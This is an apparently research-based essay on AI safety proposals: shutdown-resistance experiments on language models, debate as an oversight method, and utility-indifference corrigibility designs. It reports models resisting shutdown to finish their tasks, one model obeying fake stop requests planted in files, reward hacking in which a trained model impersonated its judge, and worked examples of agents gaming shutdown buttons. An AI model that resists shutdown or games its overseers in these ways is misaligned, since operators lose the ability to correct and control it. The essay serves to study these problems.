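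Turner's argument shows that reward need not become a model's goal, but does not rule out that it sometimes does. A model that understands how its training works might learn to aim at the score, because doing so would earn points on every task. Developers have seen models write programs that pass the automatic tests without solving the problem. These models may be pursuing the score or may have learned a habit of satisfying tests, and their behaviour alone does not show which.

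Objections to the old proposals can go out of date for the same reason. The counterexample that convinced Hibbard refutes his proposal if the learner picks actions for the reward they will bring. To apply to a trained network, the counterexample also needs the premise that the network pursues reward, which Turner's argument puts in doubt.

### The shutdown problem survived

The shutdown problem is how to design a useful agent that shuts down on request and neither prevents nor causes the request. Many of the early designs for solving it needed an editable utility function, but the problem arises under weaker assumptions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem, proved by Thornley, about agents that can affect whether somebody presses their shutdown button. If such an agent prefers what it expects if it stays on to what it expects if it shuts down, it will reliably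 try to prevent the press. The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent's preferences and choices, but it does not assume that the agent can compare any two options, so it applies to some agents that have no utility function.

The philosopher Thorstad objects to the assumption that the agent cares only about the consequences of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat what it has found on the pavement but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes may want to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request also gives the agent evidence that its operators expect something bad to happen. This is a fair objection to treating the theorem as a forecast, but it assumes an agent that already gives people's wishes enough weight. MIRI and Carey objected to the off-switch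 game because designers may fail to build such an agent.

Experiments on language models offer more direct evidence. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown lowered the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%.

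In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated whether these models had acquired a goal of surviving, though nobody had given them one. They rebuilt the experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, a stricter standard than Schlatter's. Gemini complied in 7% of runs. When it was warned that a shutdown might come and told to allow it, it complied in 84%. In the remaining runs, its written reasoning was about finishing the task or saving its work.

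They then rewrote the instructions to say that shutdown took priority over the mathematics and to explain how to comply. Compliance rose to 100% in 1,000 runs and stayed there when they told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini. All three models also complied every time if the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers. A strong drive to survive should have appeared in at least some of these conditions. The investigators did not claim that their wording would work elsewhere, and they noted that Gemini often suspected that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

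A critic commenting on Google DeepMind's write-up replied that the old theory had predicted this behaviour. The critic argued that the models resisted because shutdown would have stopped them from finishing their task, and that clear instructions merely outweighed that reason. One of the investigators answered that a model can reason this way about its current task without having a general tendency to preserve itself.

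The critic is right about the history. Omohundro's chess robot does not value survival either, and hides its plug to win more games. The problem is recognisably the same after the change of technology, but the remedy is almost completely different. The robot's goal is fixed, so its designers would have to change the utility function. A language model's goal comes largely from its instructions, so in this case a user could remove the conflict by rewriting a paragraph of them.

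Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks the experiment provides little evidence about catastrophes. Nothing harmful depended on the models' compliance, and the experiment was a single study of a single task. Once the instructions were clear, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and Google DeepMind's results suggest that even clearer instructions would have reduced it further. The point about Grok 4 somewhat understates the other models' resistance, since o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in most runs until they were told not to.

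*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., October 2026), which Thornley co-authored, answers the complaint about a single task. It takes 150 recorded sessions of software work and inserts a request to stop at ten points in each, in six wordings. With seven models, this made 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from the operator, so they didn't have to guess whether it was a trick.

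Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one collection of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on conversations with real developers. The highest rate for any model on a single collection was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Four of the seven models stayed at or below 1.1% on all three sets. Some failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine, including 60.8% of those in the developers' conversations. Models often cited unfinished work. When a request to stop mentioned that the token budget was nearly used up, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

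Without the signature check, models usually failed to comply much more often. On the second collection, Qwen failed to comply in 47.5% of tests, up from 11.7% with the check, and Anthropic's Fable 5 in 23.0%, up from none. Some of this was reasonable caution. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. The models should have ignored these requests. Fable 5 stopped for one of 32 and Qwen for none, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored a genuine request, stopped for 26, so a low rate of resistance can partly reflect a readiness to obey anyone.

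The non-compliance figures also include some harmless behaviour. In the developers' conversations, the researchers classified non-compliant responses by reason, and in 18.5% of those they classified, the model accepted the request but chose the option to postpone. None of the tests involved a catastrophe, and on the two collections of programming tasks the researchers did not run the commands that models issued after the request to stop. The study still shows that resistance is not limited to one puzzle or one model, and that it remains in 2026, usually at low rates, even when a model can confirm who is asking.

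### Have newer agents moved closer to the old model?

Models have probably come closer to behaving like expected-utility agents. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), an economics paper, cites findings that later generations of models depart less from rational choice and that training can greatly improve a model's use of Bayes' rule for updating probabilities. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks, where giving up at the first obstacle earns no reward. The critic of Google DeepMind's investigation expected this training to strengthen reasoning in which a model treats shutdown as an obstacle.

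No experiment has cleanly tested that prediction yet. The models that resisted most in Schlatter's experiment were the most capable, which fits the prediction, but capable models differ from weaker ones in many ways besides reinforcement learning. The low resistance rates in ShutdownMod don't refute it either, because developers may have trained newer models to stop on request, and the two experiments used different tasks and standards. Grok 4 resisted in 72% of runs after an instruction to comply, and Grok 4.6 resisted in at most 0.4% of signed tests on any collection, but nobody has given both models the same test.

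None of these changes has produced an explicit utility function inside a model. But an agent that works towards a result for hours and treats an interruption as another obstacle has the property that made the shutdown problem worrying, even if it lacks the explicit utility function that the early designs were meant to edit. The shutdown problem can therefore become more pressing while those designs remain obsolete.

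Some problems apply only to the kind of system they were posed for. Soares and Fallenstein's diamond problem, which involves connecting a written goal to a model of physics, does not arise in its original form for a language model, because a language model has no written goal. There is still a related question of whether a trained network's concept of diamond is the one its developers intended, but solving the original problem would not answer it.

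### Obsolete as of a given date

The label "obsolete" depends on what companies build, so it can stop being true. Better methods for finding and changing what a network has learned could make editing precise enough to falsify premise 3. Premise 2 could also fail if developers put an explicit utility function back into their systems.

Some agents already use an explicit utility function on a small scale. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing body of work on agents that ask a language model how much a person would value various options, such as what she would pay for a certain flight. The agent fits a utility function to the answers and picks the action that scores highest. The table of values is in the program around the language model, not in the model itself, and an engineer can read and edit it much like the delivery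 robot's.

When a travel-booking agent acts on a utility function fitted to a language model's judgments, the function currently misrepresents those judgments. Ford and colleagues tested six language models on flights, apartments and hotels, and found large and persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. The models were judging a person's preferences, so this result does not contradict the finding that models rank outcomes consistently for themselves. An early safety design that edits the utility function could be applied to such an agent, but a trial would have to show whether it made the agent safe. The early designs are obsolete for the chat assistants of 2026, and anyone who wants to use one on this kind of travel-booking agent has to check the design's premises again.

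## When a proposal is untested, and why proposals go untried

Suppose operators install a file-access tripwire on a program that never opens any files. The alarm stays silent for a year, and they report that the tripwire works. But a broken tripwire would also have stayed silent, so this was not a trial, which is a test that the proposal could have failed. A proposal that has only had tests of this kind is as untested as one that nobody has ever run.

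Researchers could try some untested proposals now, such as counterfactual oracles, which earn reward only for answers that nobody reads. Other proposals are not yet testable because the test needs a more capable system than anyone has. Still others are too vague to test. If an author promises an AI with "transparent" thoughts but doesn't explain what an opaque thought would look like, no experiment can count against the promise, even with better hardware.

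### Grades of trial

How much a pass shows depends on how closely the test resembles the eventual use.

| Grade | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Critics found no obvious flaw | Whether the claim is precise enough to be false |
| Formal statement | The property follows from the stated assumptions | Whether any real system meets those assumptions |
| Toy simulation | The design works in a small world that its author built | Whatever the author left out of that world |
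| Small trained network | Training can produce the property | Whether the property lasts as systems become more capable |
| Frontier model | One of the most capable current systems has the property on the tasks tested | Other tasks, and people or models working against the design |
| Deployment | The property has held up so far among real users | Rare failures, and more capable successors |

A proposal can stay at one grade for years. Koen Holtman's construction for utility indifference, for example, is supported by proofs but has not been tried on a trained network. A proposal can also skip grades, as reward learning from ratings did when it was deployed without any proof that it makes a model safe.

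Failures have to be interpreted differently from passes. A counterexample to a formal claim also refutes the claim at every later grade, but a small network may fail because it is too weak to carry out the design. For example, a test of whether honest arguments beat dishonest ones means little if neither side can argue.

### Debate, from a theorem to trained models

This last difficulty held up AI safety via debate for several years. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems whose answers people cannot check directly. Two AI debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the debater who provided the most true and useful information, and training rewards each debater for winning. Both debaters may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either to lie. The proposal rests on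 the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

One of their examples, with smaller numbers here, is counting primes. There are 25 primes up to 100, but Alice claims 26. The judge has no time to count them, but can check a single number. Alice has to split her total, and claims 16 primes from 1 to 50 and 10 from 51 to 100. Bob knows that the lower half contains only 15, so he challenges the 16, and Alice has to split it again. After at most seven splits she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 49 is prime, and the judge can see that 49 is 7 × 7. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 splits.

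Irving and colleagues proved a general result about PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. For any such problem, there is a judge, limited to quick calculations, who will reach the right answer if both sides debate perfectly. A similar judge who hears only one side can handle only problems whose answers have a short, easily checked proof. They called this an analogy, because the theorem does not show that people are good enough judges or that training leads to perfect play.

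Later theorists found further gaps. Bob wins the argument about primes because he knows which half is wrong. If he knew only that the total was wrong, he would have to guess which half to challenge. A dishonest debater can exploit this by building an argument so large that her opponent cannot find the mistake he is sure it contains. This is called the obfuscated-arguments problem. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a protocol called prover-estimator debate has made progress on it. The 2018 framework also assumed that the honest debater could simulate an exponential number of steps, a gap that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should put learning at the centre, because a method for certifying right answers does not explain how a model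 would learn to produce them.

The 2018 paper also included a toy simulation. Two players saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the four or six pixels that the players took turns revealing. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance. The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images, where a win meant beating all nine possible lies. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar could change its claim during the game, the honest player won on only 74.4% of the images with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

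The simulation was a real test, because it could have failed if misleading pixels had been easier to find than informative ones. But the players were search programs that could consult the judge thousands of times before each move. They had not been trained to debate, and the task did not require anyone to follow an argument.

In 2018, debate in ordinary language could not yet be tested with AI debaters, because dialogue systems were far worse than people. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell suggested using human debaters in the meantime. Such experiments could show whether people judge debates well, but not how training would affect an AI debater.

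### What happened once models could argue

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount the mixed early results of debate in language in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates about reading-comprehension questions did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When judges saw everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the question alone. Some of the gain in the hidden-text experiments may therefore have come from debaters quoting the text. Such quoting is useful, but it doesn't help a judge who has all the facts and cannot follow them.

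In 2025, Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger system. For a given gap in ability, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four as the stronger system improved.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge who has all the information the debaters have. One model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. In three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models they tested, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. In the other two it made no measurable difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising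 wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. With five pairings, this explanation is only a plausible hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, and more capable models could explain part of the pattern.

None of these models learned from the debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematical problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the ordinary version of this training, a model called Alice answers and is rewarded for the judge's approval. Alice soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking), and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic.

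The debate version added a critic, Bob, who earned whatever Alice didn't. If six of eight samples from the judge favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for training with an answer key. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the fallible judge alone and training with an answer key. The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters for tasks without an answer key because developers cannot tell when to stop training.

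But the result depended on limiting Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, his critiques kept getting longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long answers. Even with a limit, when the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will produce debaters who exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them.

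Carro and colleagues tested human judges in five experiments with 507 participants. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, on little-known scientific and technological topics. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help (51.3% to 48.8%). With two answers to choose from, 57.6% is only modestly better than guessing, but it is a real improvement for people who started below chance. Accuracy also rose on related questions that the debate had not covered, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that chance could explain.

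Debate has now been tested. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is false as a general rule, since an unrestricted critic can beat correct solutions. Irving and colleagues never made the claim that broadly, and wrote that its truth in any particular setting was an empirical question. The trials support the narrower claim that debate helps a weaker judge when the critic can spot errors the judge would miss and the rules limit how far either side can manipulate the judge. The most important case is still open, because nobody has trained a model through debate on questions of value or other tasks without checkable answers.

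### Why other proposals did not get this far

Debate could not be tested until a suitable system existed, and nobody can yet test whether people can judge debates between systems far more capable than any human. Researchers approximate this gap in ability, for example by hiding information from the judge or using a weaker model as the judge. Kenton and colleagues caution that their judge and debaters have similar designs and training, so a human judge of a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways.

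Proposals also go untried because of the resources they require. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, only half of each training batch improved Alice's solutions, and they had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge, so a single critique gives most of the benefit with less computation. Developers therefore have good reason to leave out the long exchanges that the PSPACE theorem is about. The longest debates in Kenton and colleagues' training had three turns, and the third helped when the judge was weak. Long debates may therefore go untried because short ones are good enough for current products, even if more capable systems would need long ones.

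Proposals can also go untried because the people who would have tested them are doing commercially useful work instead. *What just happened?*, a critical essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, says this happened to debate and two related proposals, Paul Christiano's iterated amplification and Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling. According to the essay, the originators of all three soon put their engineering effort into reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT and later ChatGPT. The researcher sees little in that work that a far-sighted developer interested only in capability would have done differently.

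The chronology supports the claim that researchers moved to other work, but it doesn't show why. The essay quotes Irving recalling that the team struggled to get models to obey instructions and decided to "make the language models stronger". Debate also needed stronger models, so this work delayed its trials but also made them possible. Proposals that depended on an explicit utility function got no comparable benefit.

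### MIRI's verdict on its own research

Sometimes a proposal's originators lose confidence in it. MIRI started a new research programme in 2017 to find foundations for AI that people could align without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

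Soares did not know whether the fault lay in how MIRI had carried out the research, in the difficulty of the subject or in the underlying theory. Only a fault in the theory would count against the ideas themselves. Another reason he gave was that the work was moving too slowly to be ready before advanced AI arrived, which has no bearing on whether the ideas were true. Many of the staff, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and a few stayed to try to rescue the project.

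This statement concerned the 2017 programme, not MIRI's earlier work on idealised agents, which MIRI went on supporting on a smaller scale. On the public record, the 2017 programme is untested. Outsiders would find MIRI's verdict hard to check because MIRI kept most of the programme's research private by default. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee said this was for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence. One aim that MIRI described publicly, finding parts of cognition that can be "very transparent as cognition", is too vague to test.

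MIRI became more pessimistic about the whole field after that. In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed and argued for keeping a substantial focus on research. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that progress had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", though it still supported some alignment research. MIRI's forecasts were about the speed of progress, so several of the abandoned ideas could still be sound.

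### Whether neglect is evidence

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means spending time developing it. Laudan thought scientists should accept the theory with the best overall record of solving problems, but can reasonably pursue a newer one that is making faster progress, even if its record is still worse. Otherwise new theories would never get the work they need to catch up.

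Abandoning a proposal means ceasing to pursue it, which doesn't require rejecting it. Soares stopped pursuing MIRI's programme without rejecting the theory behind it, and he may have been right to, since a sound idea that needs thirty years is a poor choice for someone who expects to have ten. Researchers can also pursue an idea that they don't yet accept. Irving and colleagues asked for experiments on debate because they did not know whether it would work.

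One might object that this is too generous to old ideas. People who understood the proposals have had a decade or more to try them, and researchers like being the first to show that a neglected idea works. If nobody tried a proposal, they probably saw something wrong with it.

It is reasonable to infer that a proposal is less likely to be sound if researchers dropped it without trying it, but the strength of this inference depends on how likely they were to drop it if it was sound. Suppose an untried proposal initially seems to have a 30% chance of being sound. If researchers drop 90% of unsound proposals but only 30% of sound ones, learning that they dropped this one should lower the estimate to 12.5%. But if most of them were leaving to work on language models anyway, and would have dropped 85% of sound proposals too, the estimate should fall only to about 29%.

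The reason a proposal was neglected matters more than how long it was neglected. The lack of a suitable system to test it on is almost no evidence against a proposal, because that would have delayed good and bad proposals alike. High cost is a reason to doubt that companies will adopt a design, but not a reason to doubt that the design is safe. An originator's loss of confidence is stronger evidence, since people tend to overrate their own ideas and the originator may have seen unpublished failures. In MIRI's case, the loss of confidence is weaker evidence than usual, because Soares could not tell whether the theory was at fault.

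It also matters how many people have worked on a problem and how independently they worked. A reader commenting on MIRI's January 2024 update estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever come up with original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar basic assumptions. The reader compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they all believed in absolute rest. The estimate is rough, and the comparison doesn't show that any particular abandoned idea is good. But if twenty people reject an idea because of an assumption they share, their agreement is little more evidence against it than one person's opinion.

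## Utility indifference: what was proved against it and what was not

Stuart Armstrong, the Oxford researcher who invented utility indifference, later co-wrote the best-known proof against it. The proof concerns a single formula, so Armstrong's original version, the later repairs and the designs that followed them should be judged separately. Most of them do not have the flaw it exposed.

### Armstrong's detonator

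In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person with a finger on a detonator who will destroy the AI if it turns against people. A capable AI would first take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, without otherwise changing its goals.

Suppose the AI gets 40 units of utility for cooperating, 100 for defecting successfully and 0 if the explosives destroy it. When the person presses the detonator, a quantum measurement sets off the explosives with probability 0.999. Defecting openly is worth 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. Seizing the detonator first takes time and effort but leaves the AI with 80, which is more than it gets for cooperating, so it chooses that.

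Armstrong's correction applies only to worlds where the chosen event, here the explosion, takes place. Let E be a set of worlds with the same history up to the measurement. E1 contains the worlds in E where the explosives go off and E0 those where they fail, and U(E1) and U(E0) are the average utilities of the two groups. In the E1 worlds, the AI's utility function u is replaced by

v = u − U(E1) + U(E0)

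In the example, this raises the utility of being blown up after an open defection to 0 − 0 + 100 = 100. Open defection now has a utility of 100 whether or not the explosives go off, and seizing the detonator first still has a utility of 80. The AI therefore defects openly, and the explosives almost certainly destroy it. If p is the probability of an explosion, the AI's expected utility is p × U(E0) + (1 − p) × U(E0) = U(E0), so p has no effect on its decisions. Armstrong proved this for any utility function.

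A drawback of the correction is that the explosives no longer deter the AI. If the original AI had no way to seize the detonator, it would cooperate, because 40 is more than 0.1. The corrected AI defects anyway, even though the explosives can still destroy it.

Armstrong thought engineers would need to be able to access and change u, but not to understand it. He recommended a quantum measurement because the AI cannot find out the result in advance. If the AI could work out that the explosives were certain to go off, U(E0) would be an average over impossible worlds, and computing it would mean dividing zero by zero. He also warned that an AI that rewrites itself might keep the correction but undermine its purpose, for example by raising the utility of defecting in worlds where the measurement never takes place.

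### The formula that failed

Five years later, Armstrong and three researchers at MIRI tried to use indifference to solve the shutdown problem. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, modelled an agent that acts once, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. Its normal goal is a utility function U_N, which the programmers wrote but do not trust. A second function, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function that meets five requirements:

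1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The simplest combination gives the agent a fixed reward for shutting down after the button is pressed. Suppose a delivery robot expects a utility of 10 from the rest of the day's work, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. If the reward for shutting down is 2, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Blocking the button takes 1 from the utility of the work and leaves 9, so the robot blocks it. If the reward is 20, the robot gains when the button is pressed and may misbehave to make someone press it. A reward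 of 10 removes both incentives, but if a new order raises the value of the day's work to 14, the robot again has an incentive to block the button.

Soares and colleagues therefore adapted Armstrong's method so that the payment adjusts itself. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets U_N. If someone does, it gets U_S + f(a), where a is its first action and

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

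The first term is the normal utility that the agent expects from action a if nobody presses, so it compensates the agent for the work it loses. The second term cancels whatever the agent expects to get from shutting down. After a press, the U_S terms cancel and the agent expects E[U_N | no press, a], exactly what it expects without a press. Its overall expected utility is therefore

E[U | a] = E[U_N | no press, a]

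however likely a press is. The agent will not sacrifice any of its normal goal to make a press more or less likely. It also shuts down when told to, because f(a) no longer depends on anything it does after the press. But both failures follow from the same equation.

The first failure is that the agent ignores how badly a shutdown would go, because U_S does not appear on the right-hand side. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery. A version that obeys stop commands takes a little longer to write, so it yields 99 units of normal utility, and it shuts down safely for a U_S of 0. A version that ignores stop commands yields 100, but has a U_S of −1,000 because the machines keep running after a press. For the safe version, f is 99 − 0 = 99, so a press leaves the agent with 0 + 99 = 99. For the unsafe version, f is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, so a press leaves it with −1,000 + 1,100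 = 100. The agent writes the unsafe version because f cancels the damage. Soares and colleagues proved that it would do so however small the gain in normal utility and however large the damage, which violates the fourth requirement.

The second failure comes from the condition "no press". Suppose the agent is about to see a coin toss that gives it 10 units of normal utility for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press, a] is 10. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the formula gives the agent the same utility as heads would have. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the third requirement.

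Soares and colleagues called this "managing the news", a phrase they took from the philosopher David Lewis. Such an agent would take wild gambles and arrange for a shutdown after every result except the best. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to destructive action after any disappointing result, so that people would press the button. And if it expected its programmers to shut it down after good news, it would have a reason to change the programmers, which violates the second requirement as well.

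These counterexamples hold within the model that the formula was written for, so they refute the formula. But "Corrigibility" does not conclude that indifference is hopeless. It says the second failure "may be fixable" if the agent reasons about what would have happened without a press, instead of treating the absence of a press as evidence about the coin. It describes the first as harder to fix, since the compensation that causes it is central to the method. Another version, which Armstrong published separately that year, avoided the first failure but still led agents to take bad gambles. "Corrigibility" calls the shutdown problem "wide-open".

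Part of the first failure comes from the requirements themselves. Read literally, the fifth requires an agent to pursue its normal goal exactly as before, so the agent cannot devote any resources to keeping its successors obedient, which the fourth requires. Soares and colleagues pointed out this tension and asked how much an agent should be willing to devote to keeping its successors obedient. Any design that meets both requirements has to answer that question more carefully.

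### Repairs for agents that learn from reward

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) separated three goals that earlier work had conflated. The first is a reward that depends on an event without giving the agent a reason to influence it. The second is "effective disbelief", where the agent acts as if an event could never happen. The third is a "seamless transition" from one reward to another, where the agent does not act in anticipation of the change.

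They illustrated all three with a robot at a concert. At the door, it is supposed to give wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, which it judges correctly two times in three. It loses 1 point for asking a guest for identification, and 1 point if staff, who check 1% of guests, find that it made a mistake. Later it works at the bar, where it earns 1 point for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving anyone else. The robot gives everybody a wristband, because that earns it an average of 0.99 points per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to guests who look old enough.

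One repair rewards the robot for drinks based on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. The robot's actual handouts can't affect that. Another counts only the points from guests whom staff check, so the robot behaves as if staff checked everyone. The third adjusts the robot's points when it moves from the door to the bar, adding what it could still have earned under its old reward and subtracting what it now expects to earn under the new one. This cancels the gain from handing out extra wristbands.

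The third repair is the closest to the 2015 formula, but it calculates compensation from what has actually happened so far. If a coin has already landed tails, the agent could not have earned anything more without the press, so it gets no compensation. Building the arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, so even a slight penalty for building it would deter the agent.

Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that such an agent pursues its old reward optimally before the change and the new one afterwards. Before the change, it therefore puts no resources into making the new reward achievable, so the problem with successors remains. They did not claim to have solved it, and hoped that further research would produce agents that actively help people correct them. They also admitted that the correction "isn't stable", because the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it. They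 suggested cancelling slightly less than the full value of the new reward, to give the agent a small reason to keep the correction.

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied a different problem, how interruptions affect what an agent learns. Suppose a robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, and people carry it back in whenever it rains. It may learn that going out brings less reward, although this is true only because of the interruptions. Some learning methods, such as Q-learning, avoid this mistake. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will make the best available choice next, even if someone then makes it do something else. A related method called Sarsa uses the choice the agent actually makes next, so interruptions distort its estimates, but Orseau and Armstrong showed how to correct this.

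They called such learners "safely interruptible", and nothing in the 2015 proof counts against them. But the result does not fully solve the shutdown problem. In later comments, Koen Holtman, a systems architect who works on AI safety, noted that their paper does not discuss how to build the mechanism that interrupts the agent.

### Holtman's car factory

Holtman made the most ambitious attempt to repair the 2015 design in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020, revised from a 2019 version). He claimed to satisfy all five requirements and a sixth of his own. His example is an agent that runs a car factory. It always earns 1 point for each electric car. It earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 points for each one after that. In each step it can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to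 lobby for an earlier or later press.

In Holtman's simulations, people pressed the button after the sixth step if the agent did nothing to influence them. The uncorrected agent always lobbied for delay if it had any influence. When each attempt delayed the press by at least one and a half steps, the press never came in the 25 steps simulated. Changing the value of electric cars after the press stopped the lobbying only when the value was exactly 2 points per car. At 1.5 points the agent lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

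When the button is pressed, Holtman's correction gives the agent a reward equal to the value, from that moment on, of continuing with the old goal minus the value of switching to the new one. With this correction, the agent built petrol cars for six steps, accepted the press and switched to electric cars, at every level of influence in the comparison.

Holtman also ran the 2015 formula in the simulator, where it failed because the agent could predict the press with certainty. This made the value it expected "if nobody presses" undefined, which is the division by zero that Armstrong had warned about in 2010. Holtman had to substitute an arbitrary zero. In a separate test, the agent could take a gamble that came with a free arm to press the button if it lost. An agent with the 2015 formula took the gamble at every probability of winning he tried, from 0.3 to 0.7, while Holtman's agent took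 it only when the gamble itself was worth taking.

But his agent then built the arm as well, which violates the third requirement. The agent is indifferent to whether the arm presses the button, so it has no reason to avoid building an arm that doesn't reduce its utility. Holtman responded by making interference with the button always reduce the agent's utility. One design shuts the agent down unless a control centre keeps sending signed permission to continue, so the agent would have to steal or crack a secret key to prevent a shutdown. This is sensible engineering, but it relies on the agent never finding an easy way round it.

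The correction alone did not solve the problem with successors either. When the agent could build a second assembly line, it was indifferent to whether that line would obey a stop signal. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 points for any situation where an agent with the new goal could not achieve a minimum amount. The agent then built the line that would obey. It also gave up one car to prevent a later breakdown that would have ended electric production, which it had not done without the penalty.

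This answers Soares and colleagues' question about costs by slightly relaxing the fifth requirement, since the agent now departs from its normal goal to keep shutdown workable. The new goal counts only finished cars, however, so the penalty does not apply to an unstoppable machine that makes petrol engines. Holtman did not prove that this gap could be closed, but he expected a capable agent to prefer machines it could stop, because its own plans might change, and he suggested making stoppable components cheaper to buy.

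### How much Holtman proved

Holtman's formal proofs cover the first and fifth requirements. They show that after the button press the agent acts exactly like one with the new goal, and that before it the agent acts exactly like one with the normal goal, including the penalty. Meeting the second and third depends on physical measures such as the signed permissions, and meeting the fourth depends partly on his expectation about what capable agents will prefer. Holtman acknowledges this in the paper's detailed sections, but a reader who saw only his claim to satisfy every requirement would think he had proved more.

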